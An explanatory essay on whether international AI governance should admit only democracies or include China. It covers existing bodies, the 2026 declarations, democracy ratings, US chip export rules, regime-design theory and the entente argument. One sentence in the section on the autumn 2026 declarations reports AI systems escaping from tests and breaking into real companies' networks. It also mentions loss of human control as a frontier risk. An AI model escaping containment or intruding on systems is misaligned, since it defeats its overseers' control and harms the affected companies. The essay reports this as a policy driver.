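# Should international AI governance be limited to democracies, or include China?

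## The membership question and the bodies that already exist

International AI governance is the attempt by states to manage artificial intelligence through shared rules and institutions. Governments have so far produced principles, voluntary codes, a treaty and a few standing bodies, and they disagree about who belongs in them. Some argue that democracies should write the rules and build the technology among themselves, and exclude authoritarian rivals from both. Others argue that rules cannot contain dangers that cross borders if they leave out China, the second AI power. The dispute is mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models might help someone make a biological weapon or hack a bank, or might escape human control, and the harm could spread to other countries.

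Political scientists use "regime" to mean a lasting set of rules and bodies through which states govern one matter together, not a country's political system. Every regime has an entry rule, the test a state must pass to join. A regime is a coalition of democracies if its core members are democracies and they deny some of the benefits to authoritarian rivals. It is an inclusive regime if any state, including China, can join regardless of its political system.

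### O'Keefe's open question

*Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe's plan for a regime on frontier AI, leaves the choice between these two open. The name echoes "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower set out to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Members would make three commitments. They would regulate frontier AI at home to common safety standards. They would share the benefits of safe systems, especially with poorer members, through cash or subsidised access to models or computing capacity. And they would act together to keep nonmembers from building or acquiring high-risk systems, chiefly by controlling exports of AI chips and access to cloud computing.

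The commitments are meant to reinforce each other. Benefit-sharing compensates states for the burdens of regulation and restriction, and denial to outsiders stops a nonmember with lax rules from undercutting everyone else. All of this depends on compute, the computing power that developers get from specialised chips and use to train and run AI models. A state that cannot get enough chips cannot build a frontier model, so whoever controls the chips can set conditions. O'Keefe estimated that the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricated 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch firm ASML alone made the machines needed to print their circuits. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

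O'Keefe imagined a central organisation that would issue standards for members to write into their own law, rather than a world regulator. Inspectors, peer reviews and the intelligence services of powerful members would look for lapses. He conceded that this probably works best where private companies do most of the frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. The scheme is poorly suited to governments, including democratic ones, that build frontier systems themselves or go easy on a national champion.

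The essay considers two tests for membership. US allies in Asia and Europe would form the core because they hold the supply chain, but membership "should be open to most states" that accept the package, which is a test of conduct. Near the end, O'Keefe left undecided whether only democracies should be able to join, which would be a test of political system. A Gulf monarchy that regulated its data centres strictly would pass the first test and fail the second. He added that China was trying to build its own chip industry despite export controls, and that if it succeeded, the scheme would be "seriously weakened unless China was admitted". The entry rule therefore depends partly on how long outsiders will have nowhere else to buy chips, which nobody could know in 2024.

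### Why two countries matter most

The leading frontier developers that O'Keefe listed in 2024 were all American, as were the largest cloud providers. In late 2026 the strongest public models still come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China comes second. The best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese, and they trail the American leaders by some months. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* described the United States and China as leading the global AI race, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has said that two countries and a limited number of companies have the capacity to turn AI into weapons.

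The American lead over China is only some months, so if a dangerous capability appears first in an American laboratory, a Chinese one will probably have it before any international body has agreed on a rule. Because American models are ahead, a regime that bound China and left American companies free would miss the most capable ones.

### Who belongs to what

The first bodies to take up AI were groups of democracies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich market democracies, adopted AI principles in 2019. A year later the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, and several like-minded states set up the Global Partnership on AI, which the OECD now houses. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, counted 15 founding members, which pledged to respect the OECD principles. In 2023 the G7 launched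 the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, covering areas such as tests for biological threats and spending on cybersecurity.

In May 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Canada joined 12 earlier signatories in February 2025, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Canada signs Council of Europe AI convention to address global risks*. The Logic reported that the United States and the European Union were among the 12. The United States had sought exemptions for private companies, which would take most frontier developers outside the treaty. In late 2024, the United States also announced a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Its founders included Australia, France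 and the European Union, but not China.

Their members' similar political systems have not kept these bodies consistently focused on safety. Kraus found that the G7 leaders' 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety", and attributed the change to the Trump administration, competition with China, industry lobbying and AI's commercial success. That year Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institutes' network has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

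The democracies have also opened some of their groups to non-democracies. In 2024 the United Arab Emirates was invited to join 49 other countries in the Friends Group, the Hiroshima process's wider circle, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026). The Emirates and Qatar, both monarchies, also belong to Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI supply chains, as The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) reported. In practice, membership in these groups has followed alignment with Washington about as closely as it has followed democracy.

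Every member state has a seat at the United Nations. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024, proposed an independent scientific panel to assess what is known about AI and a yearly dialogue for governments to coordinate. The General Assembly formally established both in August 2025, and the panel published its first preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). The panel issued the first of its shorter thematic briefs on 21 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The first Global Dialogue met in July 2026, and Guterres said afterwards that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined a discussion on AI before. That is a real gain in representation, but neither the panel nor the dialogue can set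 binding standards.

### The declarations of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, after several AI systems had escaped from tests and broken into real companies' networks, governments turned back to safety. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) with 22 signers from 20 states and the European Commission. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and asked UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification (how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it) and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The signers included Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates as well as Germany and Canada. The United States and China did not sign (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

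The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting of about 50 people hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. Both states and companies signed it. They pledged to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and share warnings of serious incidents. The developers that signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, also promised to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training. Outside evaluation is required only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves developers much discretion. Stanciuc (2026) observed in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the text sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak.

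Even the list of signatories is uncertain. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reported that all three attended the meeting, so the longer list may include states that attended without signing. It may also include later endorsements, since the text stayed open. By 23 November, Macron was referring to 18 heads of state and government. The wording varies too. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text include verification among the areas where results are urgent, but the Canadian text omits the word.

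The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting, but the United States did not sign, and nor did China, Google or Meta. At an earlier Paris summit, in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign, while China appears on the list of signatories released by Canada's Prime Minister's Office (2025). Both China and the United States had signed the Bletchley summit declaration in 2023. China's absence from a text may therefore be its own choice, and US membership is no more certain than China's.

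On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres called for a wider framework. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes him asking states to develop "within the next year a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" with independent oversight. In the fuller account in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026), he asks them to "begin discussions", which is a much smaller request. His proposals include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and help for countries that lack the means to apply them. He argued that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only place where the whole world is represented. He leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall under his successor. In a video message to the same summit, Macron proposed requiring companies to accept the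 principles of the Paris Call before they can access markets. His proposal follows the same logic as O'Keefe's plan, but withholds customers instead of chips.

### Entry rules and purposes

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to measure how entry rules go together with what a body is for. Their subject is the organisation that China proposed in 2025 and plans to base in Shanghai, and to place it they coded fifteen prominent AI governance instruments from public documents. They describe four kinds of entry: a body may screen members by values, by capability or by region, or it may admit any state. Their results use a fifth label, "club", for three cases. They also scored how strongly each text stresses certain principles, at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the scores into an index:

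orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Negative scores indicate a leaning toward rights and safety, and positive scores a leaning toward sovereignty and development. Their scores are grouped below by entry label.

| Entry | Instruments, with orientation score |
|---|---|
| Screened by values | Global Partnership on AI (−1.0), network of safety institutes (−1.0), G7 Hiroshima process (−1.5), Council of Europe convention (−1.5) |
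| Screened by capability | OECD principles (−1.0) |
| Regional | African Union strategy (+1.5), guide of the Southeast Asian group ASEAN (0.0), EU AI Act (−2.0) |
| Club | Statement of the BRICS group of emerging powers (+2.0), Seoul summit (−0.5), Bletchley summit (−1.0) |
| Open to all states | China's proposed organisation (+2.0), China's 2023 governance initiative (+1.5), UNESCO recommendation (+1.0), UN panel and dialogue (0.0) |

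The bodies that screen members by their values all lean toward rights and safety, and none of the open bodies does. Guey and colleagues read this as a disagreement over whether an international AI institution is meant to be cohesive, even if that keeps its membership small, or broad, even if that keeps its rules thin.

The first half of the pattern is better supported than the second. The index has three positive terms and two negative ones, so a text that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1, which is UNESCO's score. The index also counts openness as a principle, which makes open bodies more likely to score positive. Without the two Chinese documents, the open group has only one text at +1 and one below it. A separate scale for emphasis on development, from 0 to 2, supports the authors' claim better, because all four open bodies score 2 and no body that screens by values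 scores above 1. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the paper is a draft about a Chinese government proposal. They did not test whether independent coders would give the same scores, but they published the full coding, so others can check it.

The fifteen cases also predate the autumn of 2026. None of them is open to all states and also leans toward safety, but the September call and the Paris Call come close. Both are mainly about the dangers of frontier models and remain open to further signatures, and neither requires a signer to be a democracy.

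## Possible entry rules, and what a wider membership costs

People use "democracies only" to mean several different entry rules. Taken literally, it limits membership to states where voters can remove the government and courts can restrain it. In practice it often means states that have a defence or export-control relationship with the United States. Some who use it care mostly about whether a state adopts the regime's safety standards and lets others check that it keeps them. Membership could also depend on capability, which would admit states that develop frontier AI or make the chips and machines behind it. The loosest test is statehood alone, which the United Nations uses.

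These rules differ most in what an excluded state can do to get in. A government that fails a conduct test can pass a law and open its data centres to inspectors, but a one-party government that fails a test of political system would have to risk losing power, and no AI agreement would be worth that risk to it. Under an alliance rule, the ally decides whether to admit a state, sometimes for reasons unrelated to democracy. CoCom, the committee through which Western states kept technology from the Soviet bloc, included Portugal while it was a dictatorship. A capability rule would produce a small group that includes China and leaves out most democracies.

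It is often unclear which test an existing body applies. Guey and colleagues code the Global Partnership on AI as screening members by their values, and its founders cited shared democratic values. But India, Mexico and Singapore were among the founders, and V-Dem, a Swedish-based research project that rates political systems, now classes all three as autocracies. Guey and colleagues' coding also has no category for alliance or conduct, so it can group a body that admits US allies with one that admits democracies.

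### Who decides what counts as a democracy

A treaty that admitted only democracies would need a way to identify them. V-Dem typically asks five or more experts to score a country on each indicator, such as media censorship or election violence, and combines their answers into indices that run from 0 to 1. Its Liberal Democracy Index covers elections and the restraints that courts, legislatures and civil liberties place on a government between elections. V-Dem also sorts countries into four classes. Liberal democracies have free elections and strong restraints, while electoral democracies have free elections but weaker restraints. Electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections without the freedoms that would make them fair, and closed autocracies do not elect their executive in multiparty elections.

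The other widely used rating comes from Freedom House, an American organisation. Its *Countries and Territories* gives up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties, and labels each country Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

*Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts 87 democracies, and Freedom House rates 88 countries Free, but the lists differ. V-Dem classes Malaysia as a democracy and Hungary as an autocracy, while Freedom House scores Hungary higher, at 65 points to Malaysia's 53. Small differences in score can also decide a country's classification. Malaysia and Singapore both score 0.36 on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, but V-Dem counts only Malaysia as a democracy because it scores slightly higher on the index for elections (0.50 against 0.43).

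Nord and colleagues estimate that, given measurement error, the true number of democracies could be from 74 to 95. In a commentary in the same report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the breakpoints between classes arbitrary. That is tolerable in research, but if access to AI chips depended on the result, governments would have a strong reason to pressure the experts who do the scoring.

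### When a member declines

States can also become less democratic after they join. The United States would be the most important member of any AI regime, and V-Dem lowered its score from 0.75 to 0.57 between 2024 and 2025, the largest one-year fall in American history. The uncertainty range for the new score is 0.51 to 0.62. V-Dem now ranks the country 51st of 179 and has downgraded it from a liberal to an electoral democracy, mainly because of weaker checks on the president and less freedom of expression. V-Dem reassesses elections only in the years when they take place, so the election part of the score still reflects the 2024 vote. Freedom House recorded a much smaller drop, of 3 points to 81, and still rates the United States Free, although this is the country's lowest score since the 100-point scale began in 2002.

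Membership therefore depends heavily on how democratic a country must be to join. A regime limited to the 31 countries in V-Dem's top class would include Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which hold much of the chip supply chain. It would exclude the United States, Britain and Canada, and with them the three companies that make the strongest public models. Requiring only electoral democracy would admit all three countries. The United States scores 0.74 on the electoral index, comfortably above the threshold.

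The founders would also have to decide what happens to a member that no longer meets the entry test. Automatic suspension would rely on data up to a year old, and if the United States were suspended, the leading developers would no longer be bound by the rules. A vote of the other members is more flexible but hard to win. The European Union can suspend the voting rights of a state that breaches its values only after all the other governments agree that the breach is serious, and they have never done so for Hungary. A regime could instead apply the test only on entry and accept that some members will later fail it.

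There is a case for patience with members whose democracy is declining. Nord and colleagues find that countries have reversed roughly 70 percent of the declines that began in the current worldwide wave, often around the first election afterwards. South Korea was on their list of declining countries a year ago and now nearly qualifies as recovering. But they also list 44 countries now in decline, including Britain and Italy, so a coalition of democracies should expect to face the problem regularly.

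### The hard cases

The table gives the two ratings for ten states whose admission would be contested or consequential. The scores from Nord and colleagues describe the end of 2025, before Hungary's election of April 2026. The "Restraints" column gives V-Dem's separate index for courts, legislatures, the rule of law and civil liberties. The last column shows how the United States planned to treat each state under its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, an export rule for AI chips.

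| State | Liberal democracy score and class | Restraints | Freedom House | US chip rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 0.70, liberal democracy | 0.89 | 93, Free | Exempt |
| United States | 0.57, electoral democracy | 0.75 | 81, Free | Issued the rule |
| Singapore | 0.36, electoral autocracy | 0.77 | 48, Partly Free | Capped |
| Hungary | 0.32, electoral autocracy | 0.67 | 65, Partly Free | Capped |
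| India | 0.26, electoral autocracy | 0.58 | 62, Partly Free | Capped |
| Turkey | 0.11, electoral autocracy | 0.23 | 32, Not Free | Capped |
| Qatar | 0.09, closed autocracy | 0.35 | 25, Not Free | Capped |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.08, closed autocracy | 0.26 | 18, Not Free | Capped |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.05, closed autocracy | 0.18 | 9, Not Free | Capped |
| China | 0.04, closed autocracy | 0.14 | 9, Not Free | Denied |

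Whether Singapore qualifies for membership can depend on which index is used. It scores slightly above the United States on restraints, although the gap is well within the margin of error. Singapore therefore looks as suitable as the United States if an AI regime mainly needs members whose governments obey their own laws, but it would fail a requirement that voters can replace the government. It has also joined the September 2026 call for mandatory testing, which the United States has not, so on that evidence it does better on conduct.

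Hungary and Turkey would pass an alliance test because both belong to NATO, but they fail V-Dem's test of democracy. Hungary would be more awkward to exclude because it belongs to the EU. The AI Act applies there as it does in Germany, and goods move freely between the two countries, so a chip regime that admitted Germany but not Hungary would need some kind of border inside the single market. India fails V-Dem's test and is rated only Partly Free, but it is the world's most populous country, and the United States has courted it as a counterweight to China. A coalition that excluded India would struggle to claim that it represented most people who live under elected governments.

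The Gulf monarchies are the hardest case for an entry rule based on political system. American companies are building large AI data centres with partners in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Yet Freedom House gives Saudi Arabia and China the same score, and their V-Dem scores differ by only 0.01, so no reasonable threshold on either scale would admit one and exclude the other. A rule that treats them differently has to use another criterion, such as alliance or conduct.

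In *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*, Turkel wants AI to serve democratic values, but he also praises an infrastructure partnership between American companies and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. He defends the project on the grounds that American law, disclosure rules and congressional oversight govern it, even though not every partner comes from a democracy. This defence relies on the partners' conduct rather than their countries' form of government. That may be a good reason to trust the project, but a Chinese fund could in principle accept the same conditions. Turkel would presumably still refuse it, which suggests that his choice of partners depends partly on their countries' alliance with the United States.

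Taiwan has the opposite problem. It would meet tests of political system, alignment and capability, but most states do not recognise it and it has no seat at the United Nations. A regime open to all states would therefore leave out the most important chip manufacturer. The World Trade Organization gets around this by admitting customs territories as well as states, and both China and Taiwan are members. The American chip rule avoided the question of statehood by listing "destinations", as the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) shows.

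### The AI Diffusion Rule

That rule was the most detailed attempt so far to sort the whole world for access to AI. The US Department of Commerce announced it on 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips almost anywhere, with exemptions for some buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes three levels of treatment. Certain "allies and partners" could buy chips without a licence. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, faced a presumption of refusal. For all other countries, officials would normally approve licences until the country reached a fixed quota, and then refuse them.

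Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* reported 18 exempt allies, including France, and about 120 countries with quotas. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* listed the other 17 allies: Britain, Ireland, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Canada, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand.

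All 18 are democracies by V-Dem's measure, and 16 are in its top class, but the list was narrower than a coalition of democracies. It left out 19 of NATO's 32 members, and V-Dem now classes 16 of those 19 as democracies, including Poland, Portugal, Czechia and Estonia. Estonia ranks fifth in the world on the Liberal Democracy Index, ten places above Germany. NATO membership wasn't required either, since six of the 18 are outside the alliance. The Bureau's announcement gave no test for who counted as a partner. The inclusion of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands suggests that a place in the chip supply chain helped, but that would not explain why New Zealand was included.

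Companies faced different tests. The full exemption depended on both where a buyer was located and where it had its headquarters, so an Emirati company's data centre in Germany would not have qualified. Exempt buyers also had to promise that they would not, without permission, rent out the chips to train the most advanced closed models for companies from outside the group. A company from the United States or a partner country could obtain one authorisation to build data centres nearly worldwide, but it had to keep at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in the United States and partner countries, and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its controlled chips in the United States.

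Companies from the quota countries could apply too, for set amounts in set places, if they met security conditions. Small orders, up to the equivalent of about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips per buyer each year, were exempt from the quotas. The rule therefore applied something close to an alliance test to countries and a partial conduct test to companies. A Polish or Indian company could qualify for more chips by securing its data centres, but the published scheme did not include any steps by which Poland or India could join the top group.

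Some of the objections came from the democracies it had left out. Turkel reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market". Seven Republican senators and companies including Nvidia and Oracle argued that the quotas would push friendly countries towards Chinese chips. The companies' forecast deserves some suspicion because they stood to lose sales, but the Baltic states had no sales at stake.

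The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them. The episode shows that ranking friendly states harms diplomatic relations, and that a new government can withdraw an entry rule its predecessor wrote alone. Because the main requirements never took effect, there is no evidence from this case on whether countries with quotas would have bought Chinese chips instead.

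### Breadth against depth

The entry rule also affects how strict a regime's other rules can be. Political scientists distinguish a regime's breadth, which is how many of the relevant states it covers, from its depth, which is how much its rules demand of them. Many expect a trade-off between the two, because each reluctant member is another government that has to agree to the rules.

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal argued in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001) that states choose entry rules to suit the problem they face. They expected narrower membership where members are tempted to cheat, and also where states are unsure of one another's intentions, since a demanding entry test reveals who is serious. They expected wider membership where states mainly disagree about how to divide the benefits and burdens, because more members allow more bargains. Frontier AI gives states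 reasons for both. A small group may be better at preventing cheating, which is a risk because a developer that secretly skips safety tests may gain an advantage worth billions. But poorer states want access to models and chips in return for their cooperation, and a larger group leaves more room for such deals.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) proposes a way to get some of the benefits of both wide membership and deep cooperation. In its formal model, states differ in how much cooperation they want. If all of them join at the start, the reluctant ones weaken the common rule. If the states that want the most cooperation begin alone, and admit others only as their preferences come close enough, the regime can grow and still end up requiring more cooperation than one open to everybody from the beginning.

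This is encouraging for supporters of a coalition of democracies, with two reservations. The model starts with the states that most want strict rules, which are not necessarily the most democratic ones. Bahrain, a closed autocracy, signed both of the autumn 2026 declarations that the United States did not sign. The coalition can also grow only if outsiders still want to join later. If access to chips is the main attraction, it weakens as China's own chip industry improves, so a coalition that plans to admit China eventually may have less to offer each year it waits.

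In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), Gilligan showed that the trade-off depends on an assumption that all members must adopt the same level of policy. If an agreement lets each state commit to a different level, a reluctant state can join with a modest promise and the others need not lower theirs. Some AI commitments would work this way, such as spending on safety research or the frequency of outside audits. But stricter rules elsewhere give little protection if one member lets a company publish a model that helps people make biological weapons.

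All of this assumes that states want to join. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, name incentives to participate as one of the main difficulties for a body that sets AI safety standards, and suggest that shared access to frontier systems might help. Nordhaus tested a harsher incentive, tariffs on nonmembers, in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Any country gains from a stable climate whether or not it cuts its own emissions, so each is tempted to leave the cuts to others. In his model of 15 world regions, voluntary agreements achieved very little. When members charged a small tariff on all imports from nonmembers, a large, stable club formed and made much deeper cuts.

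O'Keefe's proposal to deny chips to outsiders resembles Nordhaus's tariff. But the tariff works because a country can escape it by changing its conduct, in this case by adopting the club's carbon price. A regime that admits only democracies penalizes China without offering that escape. The penalty may still slow China down, but it gives Beijing no reason to regulate its developers more strictly.

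### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much depth a regime would have to gain to make up for lost breadth. The numbers are invented. Suppose the world starts with a total AI risk of 1, and each country's part of it is proportional to its frontier compute. Let x be the outsider share, the fraction of that compute in states outside the regime. A strict club cuts its members' risk by 80 percent and leaves the outsiders' risk unchanged, so the risk that remains is:

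club = x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.2 + 0.8x

An inclusive regime covers 98 percent of compute, but its members agree only on weaker rules, which cut their risk by half:

inclusive regime = 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.51

The club does better as long as 0.2 + 0.8x is below 0.51, which holds until x reaches about 39 percent. If a fifth of the world's compute is outside, for example, the club leaves 0.36 of the original risk. On these assumptions, the club keeps its advantage even with a fairly large outsider.

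However, exclusion might lead outsiders to hurry, share less about accidents or drop precautions they would otherwise have taken. If it doubles the risk they pose, the remaining risk under the club is 2x + 0.2(1 − x), and the break-even point falls to about 17 percent. With a fifth of compute outside, the remaining risk is 0.56, and the club does worse than the inclusive regime. Exclusion could also reduce the risk outsiders pose, since a state without enough chips may be unable to build the most dangerous systems. If exclusion halves that risk, the club does better whatever the value of x. Much of the disagreement about China is over which of these effects is larger.

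The result is also sensitive to how strict each regime turns out to be:

| Club cuts members' risk by | Inclusive regime cuts it by | Break-even x if outsiders do not react | Break-even x if exclusion doubles their risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| 80% | 30% | 63% | 28% |
| 80% | 70% | 14% | 6% |
| 60% | 50% | 18% | 7% |

The bottom row matters because democracies may not agree on strict rules. The G7's recent loss of interest in safety suggests that an 80 percent cut is optimistic. The second row is for readers who doubt that China and the United States could agree on much.

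The same arithmetic can be applied to Gilligan's argument. Suppose again that a fifth of compute lies outside the club, and that states with 18 of those 20 percentage points join on the weaker terms while the original members keep cutting their risk by 80 percent. The remaining risk is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.27, lower than under either of the other regimes. This works only if the original members keep their strict rules while competitors under looser ones catch up, and the original members' companies would certainly lobby against doing so.

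The calculation assumes that every member complies. If a state with 20 percent of compute joined the inclusive regime and ignored its rules, the remaining risk would rise from 0.51 to 0.61, and the other members might relax their guard, believing it was complying. The calculation also takes x as fixed, although the entry rule partly determines it. A rule admitting only democracies would exclude data centres in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, even where American companies supplied the chips and ran the models. Over time, x also depends on how many chips China can make itself.

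The most serious simplification is treating risk as proportional to compute, which it need not be. A single developer with a small share of the world's chips could train a model that helps someone start a pandemic. Ho and colleagues also cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a developer with one fiftieth of the compute behind today's best model could match that model in about three and a half years. The 2 percent of compute that the inclusive regime leaves uncovered might therefore carry far more than 2 percent of the risk.

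Outsiders' share of compute could also overstate the danger they pose. If the worst risks, such as loss of human control, appear first in the most capable models, they will probably appear first in American laboratories, and a country some months behind could learn from the first accidents. In the formula, x should therefore be the outsiders' share of the risk. If outsiders held 20 percent of the compute but accounted for half of the risk, the club would leave 0.6 of the total risk and do worse than the inclusive regime, even if outsiders did not react to being excluded. If they accounted for only a tenth of the risk, the club would leave 0.28.

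## The case for a coalition of democracies

The best-known argument for keeping China out comes from people who expect AI to become the main source of national power within a few years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made an influential version of it in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its rivals' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported its strategy for promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the holdouts would eventually be better off giving up the competition than facing a stronger opponent.

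Amodei returned to the idea in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Coalition members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another against hostile uses of AI, and refuse to use AI for repression. Democracies would start the coalition, and countries that are "less naturally aligned but prepared to meet the coalition's standards" could join later. Formally, these later members would be judged by their conduct. But a one-party state that accepted the standard on repression would have to give up tools it uses to stay in power, so China could join only by changing how it governs.

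In December 2024, Zelikow, Cuéllar and two colleagues proposed a more moderate version in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*. The colleagues were Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government. They want a small inner group, built on cooperation between the American and British safety institutes, to study what enemies could do with advanced AI. This may mean training models specifically for their capacity to cause harm, which no government would want to do in front of a rival. They would allow much wider cooperation outside this group. They would welcome China into a group of compute suppliers if it set up its own safety institute, and they want to keep it involved in the international scientific report on AI safety.

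Zelikow and colleagues also argue that universal bodies have a poor record of controlling dangerous technology. They describe the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions as discouraging precedents and nuclear non-proliferation as a mixed one. They give little detail, and the comparison is one-sided because the G7 has produced no binding rules on AI either.

These texts come from a small circle with money at stake. Matheny and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another of the four, commented on drafts of Amodei's June essay. Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese models and, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in May 2026. A bloc that shut out Chinese developers would probably help its sales. But the company has given up some revenue for this position. In *Countering China's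 Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his Senate testimony as Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra (2025) said that it refuses to serve companies majority-owned from China, wherever they are based. Nvidia, whose commercial interest is the opposite, argues that America wins by selling its chips widely. These commercial motives are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not show that it is wrong.

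In its strongest form the argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI will decide which countries have military and economic power.
2. An authoritarian lead would be worse than a democratic one, because AI can replace the people on whom repression depends.
3. Democracies can hold a lead.
4. A lead makes it easier to develop AI safely and to bargain with China.
5. The benefits of membership will draw in other countries, so the coalition will grow.

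### AI as the source of national power

Amodei expects AI companies to build what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that matches the best human experts. A government with 100 million of them could put 10 million each on military strategy, making drones, weapons research, and other tasks. He thinks a country even three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War.

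The best evidence so far comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition with China, reports that the developers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the flaws. A lead of a few months can therefore matter a great deal in cybersecurity.

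It is less clear that the same holds for military power as a whole, because armies also need factories and electricity. Chhabra told the Senate that China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's, and that its shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times as large. In 2024 China added over ten times as much net generating capacity as the United States. He was urging senators to use AI to catch up, but the same figures are also a reason to think that a country with slightly weaker models and many more factories could gain more military strength from AI.

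Nuclear weapons are another reason for doubt, since a country that faced conquest by drones could threaten a nuclear response. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei replies that powerful AI might locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. He concedes that perhaps none of this is feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence. Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* allows that AI far beyond human ability could produce a "wonder weapon", but notes that expert predictions shift almost monthly and that governments may take time to recognise such a system when it arrives.

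The premise is therefore well supported for cyber operations and speculative for war in general. It also supports the case for including China, because if a lead in AI decides which countries can conquer others, China has strong reason to treat exclusion as a threat to its survival.

### Repression without human enforcers

Dictators need police, soldiers and censors, and some of them will refuse to carry out the worst orders. Amodei argues that AI could remove this limit on dictators' power. Models could read a whole country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, and armed drones could break up protests that soldiers might refuse to fire on. He fears that people could never overthrow such a government. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications to control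 ethnic minorities.

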